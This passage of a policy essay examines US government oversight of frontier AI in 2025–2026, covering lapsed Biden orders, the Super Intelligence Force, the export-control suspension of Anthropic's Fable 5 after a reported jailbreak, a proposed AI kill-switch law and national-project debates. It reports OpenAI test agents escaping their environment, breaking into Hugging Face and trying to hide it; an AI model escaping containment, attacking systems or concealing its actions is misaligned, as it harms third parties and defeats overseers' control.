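Some tasks lapsed because the bodies involved no longer existed. A new committee on hiring AI experts was supposed to send a representative to the AI and Technology Talent Task Force, which Biden had created in the executive order that Trump revoked. USAID, the foreign aid agency, was to report on its AI work every year for at least five years, starting on 21 July 2025, but the Trump administration closed the agency three weeks before that date.

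Outsiders cannot check whether agencies carried out many of the other orders, because Biden asked for classified tests or private reports to the president. Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, so agencies no longer have to carry out any that remain unfinished.

### Who investigated the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The incident is a good test of what the government could find out for itself, because an American company's software attacked another company.

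OpenAI began by investigating itself. It told reporters that it was working with outside advisers and that its own Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the work (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted OpenAI to release its complete records so that independent researchers could work out what had happened.

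OpenAI and two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published investigations that August, but no federal agency did. The FBI or another agency may have helped in private, since investigators seldom discuss open cases, but the public had to rely on OpenAI, the company responsible, and on outsiders who needed its records.

The company had not found everything. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a 27-year-old independent researcher in Germany, later discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send strange files to the site's servers as early as 13 May. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, other researchers who saw the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no sign that the attempt had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event. It had reported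 the theft of one user's credential, but the researchers thought the probing went further.

Wiedermann-Moeller found this without a security clearance or a supercomputer. A federal team with a few people of his ability could presumably have found it too if the government had assigned anyone to look for it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which Biden created, might have done it. The board brought officials and private experts together to study major hacks. In 2024 it published a very critical report that blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft for letting Chinese hackers read American officials' email. The board had no power to demand documents, but Microsoft cooperated. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were studying Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

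### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a corporate lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out that he is not an AI researcher and that the force is not a laboratory. The other leaders are Kupor, Michael and Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission.

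The task force's first case involved Anthropic, Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. During tests between May and August, the company's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". Clayton said they had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. In a television interview on 17 October, he said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The article also reported that the force was considering making companies report incidents.

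The White House's AI task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. It also commissioned a study of AI's risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The study will cover threats to computer systems and infrastructure, biological dangers, and whether developers can control their models and be held accountable for them. Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Marc Andreessen, among others, to the council in March 2026, so some of the advisers have large stakes in the industry they are assessing.

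According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the leaders divided the work so that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a group on the accord, while Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Michael is an awkward choice for that job because of his part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and companies may hesitate to report their failures to him.

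The Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's and coordinate cases against people who misuse AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, it took over the staff and open cases of a group the department had formed in January. That group's main purpose had been to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force's lawyers know how to bring a case, but they would need technical help to work out what an AI agent had done.

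By November the task force was relying less on threats. On 12 November its members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reported that they also urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for reported incidents for the next 12 months. IBTimes UK noted that the administration had still not announced any requirement to report.

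The change of approach is defensible. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and their reports have exposed many hazards. But aviation also has the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates every serious accident with its own experts and can demand evidence. The force has begun work on confidential reporting without an investigator like the board.

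The force's report to Trump is due in February 2027. Until then, the force mostly coordinates existing departments.

### Experts on the payroll or on contract?

Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that the government must build up much more expertise of its own. Their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in August 2026, lists state capacity as one of seven areas in which the government should act. Their main concern is AI that automates AI research. Progress might then speed up with little warning, and officials who only then started hiring would be too late. They present their proposals as worth adopting even if the danger never appears. Technical staff fit that description because agencies also need them to buy and use AI.

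But Fist and colleagues do not think staff are enough, since much of the best information "remains inside company walls". They want companies to publish more of the science voluntarily, and want Congress to require disclosures about risk management and incidents. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only internally. The Hugging Face attack supports their view that the government needs both skilled staff and company information, since investigators needed skill to recognise what the agents had done and OpenAI's records to explain it.

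The other view is that a small expert staff can hire whatever help it needs. Non-profits and private firms can pay more than the government, recruit foreigners and start work in days. This approach worked for GPS, which was designed by a joint office that relied heavily on engineers from the Aerospace Corporation. Biden leaned towards this view, telling agencies in section 4.1 to be clear about what they did better than industry and to use contractors for other work where appropriate.

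Contractors are a poor substitute for expert staff, though, if nobody in the agency can judge their work. Dozens of contractors helped build HealthCare.gov, the website for buying health insurance that the government launched in 2013. It failed on the first day because no one in charge had understood how far from ready it was. A small group of experienced engineers then got it working within weeks, and the government created a permanent digital service the next year. Both events suggest that a few skilled people in the right jobs matter more than a large department.

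AI evaluators have another weakness as contractors, because they can usually examine a model only if its developer allows it. An evaluator that criticises a company too harshly may lose access. The government could reduce this problem by paying evaluators itself and making access a condition of its contracts with AI companies, but it would still need staff who knew what access to ask for.

Cryptography is an encouraging example because the NSA kept its mathematicians after losing control of the field decades ago, and NIST has cryptographers too. In 2026, AI companies' discoveries raised fears about the codes that protect banks and governments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that when officials met the accord's signatories in December, they could repeat the government's own assessment that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread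 threat".

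## Could the government have forced companies or taken over, and should it have?

Biden's officials asked AI companies to cooperate, although the president already had several ways to give the companies orders, and Congress could have added more. Trump's officials went further in June 2026, when they made Anthropic withdraw a model three days after its release. By then, some people outside the administration had proposed putting frontier AI under a single national project.

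### What the law allows

The mildest power is to demand information, as Biden did under the Defense Production Act (DPA) when he created his reporting duty in 2023.

The government can also attach conditions to things that companies want from it. In January 2025, Biden issued an order offering federal land for AI data centres to developers who would pay to build and power them and follow security standards. Trump revoked the order in July. Such conditions affect only companies that accept the offer, and a company that dislikes them can build on private land.

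A priority order is stronger. Under the DPA, the president can put the government's order ahead of those from a company's other customers, and the company generally has to accept it. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 such orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. Officials could use one to get AI chips or cloud computing before other customers. The maximum fine for disobeying is $10,000, a trivial amount for an AI company, but the person responsible can also go to prison for up to a year.

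In February 2026, Hegseth threatened a less ordinary use of the Defense Production Act, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can normally reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without its two prohibitions. Hegseth could have replied that the Pentagon was already using the model and only wanted a different licence. The Commerce Department can also override a supplier's grounds for refusal.

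Hegseth would have had a weaker case under the Defense Production Act if he had wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude. The retrained model would have been a new product, and Anthropic could also have objected on First Amendment grounds, because some courts have treated computer code as speech. Hegseth never issued the order and used the supply-chain laws instead, so no court decided how far the act applies to software.

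Officials can use export controls to stop a company from supplying something at all. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. The rules also cover "deemed exports", the sharing of controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can get up to 20 years in prison. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The bureau has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

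The government would need a new statute to require a licence for every frontier model, at home as well as abroad. Congress went further than that with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which the government owned practically all the country's nuclear material and the plants that produced it. Private firms could not own reactors until Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, or the fuel until 1964. But there was hardly any private nuclear industry to buy out in 1946.

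A president who tried to take over an AI company without Congress's approval would probably lose in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. No law authorised the seizure, and five years earlier Congress had decided against giving presidents such a power in labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its wishes, a test that courts still use.

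In 1952 the DPA allowed the government to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers considered that process too slow for the crisis. Congress let the provision lapse the following year, so a president who seized OpenAI today would have even less statutory support than Truman had.

If Congress authorised a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners "just compensation", normally the market value. By September 2026 Anthropic's reported valuation was more than four times all federal research and development funding for 2025. The government can also have to pay for a temporary seizure. In 1951 the Supreme Court made it cover losses at a coal mine it had run for a few months during the Second World War, although the sum was only about $2,200.

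### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that wanted it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report within three days of the model's release.

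At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A green-card holder could therefore still use Fable 5, but a British engineer working at Anthropic on a temporary visa could not.

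Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the government's action the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

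### Why did the government do it?

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak". As Anthropic understood it, the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. He said a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He believed the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

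Anthropic spent the next two weeks testing that claim. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so officials with a copy of Amazon's report could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a company suing over the directive.

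In the government's defence, officials could not be sure on the first day how far the jailbreak would go. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If a simple prompt had given the public that ability, waiting two weeks for test results would have been reckless. But this is a reason to suspend the model for everybody, since American criminals can break into a power company as easily as foreign ones, and Lutnick's order left Americans free to use it.

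Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the directive at a House hearing in July. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before Lutnick acted. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the office that did such work. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the original safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see how they could have justified an emergency order.

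Some people suspected a grudge against Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Neither fact shows why Lutnick acted, but the government gave no reasons, so people were left to guess.

### Was the directive lawful?

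Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground does not easily justify an order that covered every foreigner, including Canadians.

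A more basic difficulty was that using a model over the internet may not count as exporting it. Someone in Paris who asks Claude a question receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on a server that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters evidently thought existing law did not cover it.

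Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply. Officials could argue that giving foreign companies access to a model amounts to giving away the technology, because they can copy some of its abilities through distillation. But in a similar case, the export rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

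Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible case. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. Those items may include cyberattack tools, so the law might cover some of Fable 5's answers. On that theory, officials could block dangerous answers, but they could block the whole model only if Anthropic's filters did not work. He thought the legal basis was clearest for controlling the model's weights. That would hardly have affected customers, who never receive the weights, but it could have shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic who were needed to fix the problem.

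Members of Congress also had doubts. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later told the House hearing that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

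Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, the company dropped the case after access returned, so the court never ruled.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the controls, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and letting Anthropic's own foreign staff use it. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

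In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In its own, more specific list, the company promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but stops more harmless requests from programmers.

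Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years, so several of these promises extended what it was already doing. More importantly, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal. Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei, who had quarrelled with the administration for months.

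At the July hearing, Kessler said that other companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route in Trump's June order. A company that has paid for its own research can still refuse a request for early access, but after June 2026 it had to consider that BIS might respond by using those tools.

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, and Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, thought that this kind of pressure could do lasting damage. They compared Anthropic's treatment with that of Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. In 2020 Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators. They responded by stopping the stock-market listing of his company Ant Group, then punished much of the technology industry. Alibaba has since lost about two-thirds of its value,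 and venture capital funding in China has collapsed.

They do not expect American companies to suffer as badly, and so far they have been right. The directive lasted eighteen days, and investors kept raising Anthropic's valuation. But the damage they describe could take years to appear, because it would consist of companies never founded and researchers who went elsewhere. They also criticise the companies' leaders for making frightening claims about AI without a plan for working with the government on the dangers.

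### A law for stopping a model

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power, along with protection against political favouritism, in an essay published that month. Rozenshtein similarly argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to set standards and a procedure.

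One bill would create part of this power. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu had also signed the June letter to Lutnick, and he evidently thought he could doubt an improvised shutdown and still support a lawful one.

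The bill would let the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency order AI companies to include a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that the problem is not that easy to fix. A shutdown switch works only on a copy of the model that the company controls, so it would do nothing about stolen weights or an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Somebody also has to notice the danger. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any point during that time if it had known what they were doing.

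### Proposals for a national project

The best-known argument for a government-led effort is "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that the U.S. government would start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

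He did not think this had to mean nationalisation. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with the government or an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the most dangerous period had passed, private companies would develop the civilian uses, as Boeing had drawn on its military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

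Aschenbrenner's main reason was that a democracy should control its most powerful weapons. If superintelligence is such a weapon, the head of an AI company would command something like a private nuclear arsenal. The American armed forces could already seize power, he wrote, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have held them back for centuries. He said that companies have no comparable restraints and that their special governance arrangements had "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

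Aschenbrenner also thought that no company could protect its weights from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, and that competing companies would not slow down together when safety required it. He admitted that the government might do badly. Before the Manhattan Project, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research and made him wait months for it. Aschenbrenner was "not confident" that a government project would handle the safety decisions competently, but he thought start-ups would handle them worse.

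His argument depends heavily on superintelligence arriving soon and being decisive in war. If AI turns out to be more like electricity, a government would gain little by moving all the AI researchers to one secure site.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Despite the name, the plan was closer to the way the Pentagon buys aircraft than to the way the Army built the atomic bomb. Congress would fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies its highest priority rating under the DPA. Private companies would still build the models, and the government would oversee them as a customer, through contract terms and programme managers.

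Trump later compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but it leaves the companies as they are.

### Would one project be safer?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued that a crash programme could provoke an attack. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They wrote that the United States could not hide data centres on the scale required, and that China might fear the Americans would gain permanent dominance or lose control of what they had built. China could respond with sabotage, starting with cyberattacks and escalating to missiles if necessary. They called this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

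But this objection applies to any visible rush towards superintelligence, whether a government or a company funds it. A Chinese general who feared it would not be much reassured to learn that OpenAI was in charge rather than the Pentagon. A national project would make matters worse mainly by removing doubt about its purpose, since people can still mistake a company's data centre for one that runs ordinary office software.

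Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, compared having one Western AGI project with having several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would not have to race against other American ones, which might leave it more time for safety, but it might also push China to race harder. They were unsure how a single project would affect security, because it would be easier to guard but spies would want its secrets more.

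Hadshar and Davidson worried most that centralising AI development would concentrate power. If several organisations have AI of similar quality, each limits what the others can do. If there were only one project, the people running it might use it to take control of the country, and no rival laboratory would have the knowledge to expose them or the means to resist. The pair tentatively concluded that centralising would be a mistake.

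Aschenbrenner would answer that the constitution already restrains people with dangerous weapons. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in 2026 gives some support to both sides. As Aschenbrenner would expect, a federal court overturned much of what Trump and Hegseth did. But Anthropic could bring the case only because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and customers. If its researchers had been working for Hegseth, those who objected to the clause could have resigned, but Hegseth would have kept the model.

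### The case for and against public ownership in 2026

Supporters of public ownership could point to new evidence in 2026, including the intrusions by OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's admission that its security was inadequate. Both companies were under pressure to release new models before their competitors. A public owner could order a laboratory to delay a model or cut its systems off from the internet, even at great commercial cost, without stretching export law. If AI becomes as profitable as investors hope, the public would also receive the profits.

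A government can borrow to buy a valuable asset, so price, the most obvious objection to a takeover, does not rule one out by itself. Keeping the staff would be harder, because the government can't make researchers stay even if it takes the chips and weights. Its earlier failures to recruit AI experts suggest that many would leave for companies abroad or new ones at home.

Public ownership would also put the government in charge of regulating its own work. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics complained for years that it neglected safety in order to promote the industry. Congress split it up in 1974. An administration that owned the leading AI laboratory and wanted it to beat China would have similar reasons to overlook a bad test result, whereas officials are freer to be suspicious of a company they don't own.

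The government can gain some control over a company without buying all of it. In August 2025 the Trump administration exchanged chip subsidies for about a tenth of Intel's shares, with no seat on the board. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI company could let the president veto the export of its model weights or the release of a dangerous model. It would cost far less than a takeover, but unless Congress specified the allowed reasons for a veto, it would leave as much room for favouritism as Lutnick's letter did.

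### Critics who reject the premise

The AI Now Institute rejects the idea that the government was ever an outsider that might now have to take control. It argues that talk of imminent AGI helps companies attract investment, gives officials an excuse to neglect the harm existing systems do, and narrows the debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down. The institute treats the failed Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a warning, and argues that a new Manhattan Project would benefit the companies that already dominate the industry more than any government help so far.

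The institute supports its doubts about AGI with a survey in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. The survey dates from 2025, before Mythos, so it is a poor guide to what the newest models can do. The institute's complaint about officials holds up better because it does not depend on a forecast. A government that wants its companies to win a race has a reason not to regulate them. The Fable 5 directive fits this complaint poorly, since a government that was helping its leading companies would not normally switch off one of their best products. But the government restored the product within three weeks and imposed no lasting rule on the rest of the industry.

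Sacks argues that AI companies don't need the government to restrain them. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI developers needed to "pace the frontier", and Altman agreed. Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied on 13 September in a post quoted by Townhall (2026). "You guys are the frontier," he wrote, and he told them to "go ahead". He said that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could stop building them without waiting for a regulator. He added that they had selfish reasons to be careful, because a serious cyberattack could expose them to enormous lawsuits and customers prefer predictable products. He suspected that they wanted rules that would burden their competitors.

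OpenAI soon gave Sacks some support by pausing the training of its latest models without asking anyone's permission. A pause lasting months would be harder, because a company that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. Sacks answers that Anthropic and OpenAI have a "duopoly" on the most advanced AI, so the two could slow frontier development by themselves. But this conflicts with his warning in July that waiting for official permission could lose America the race to China. If the American lead is too small to risk on a short review, it is also too small to risk on a voluntary pause.

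Sacks also told the companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence while mocking their request for relief from antitrust law. Antitrust lawyers warn their clients against agreements between dominant competitors to hold back a product. Under the DPA, however, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors for national defence, and companies that keep to it have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 so that suppliers could coordinate deliveries of masks and other medical equipment. Amodei and Altman would still need government approval, because the attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work.
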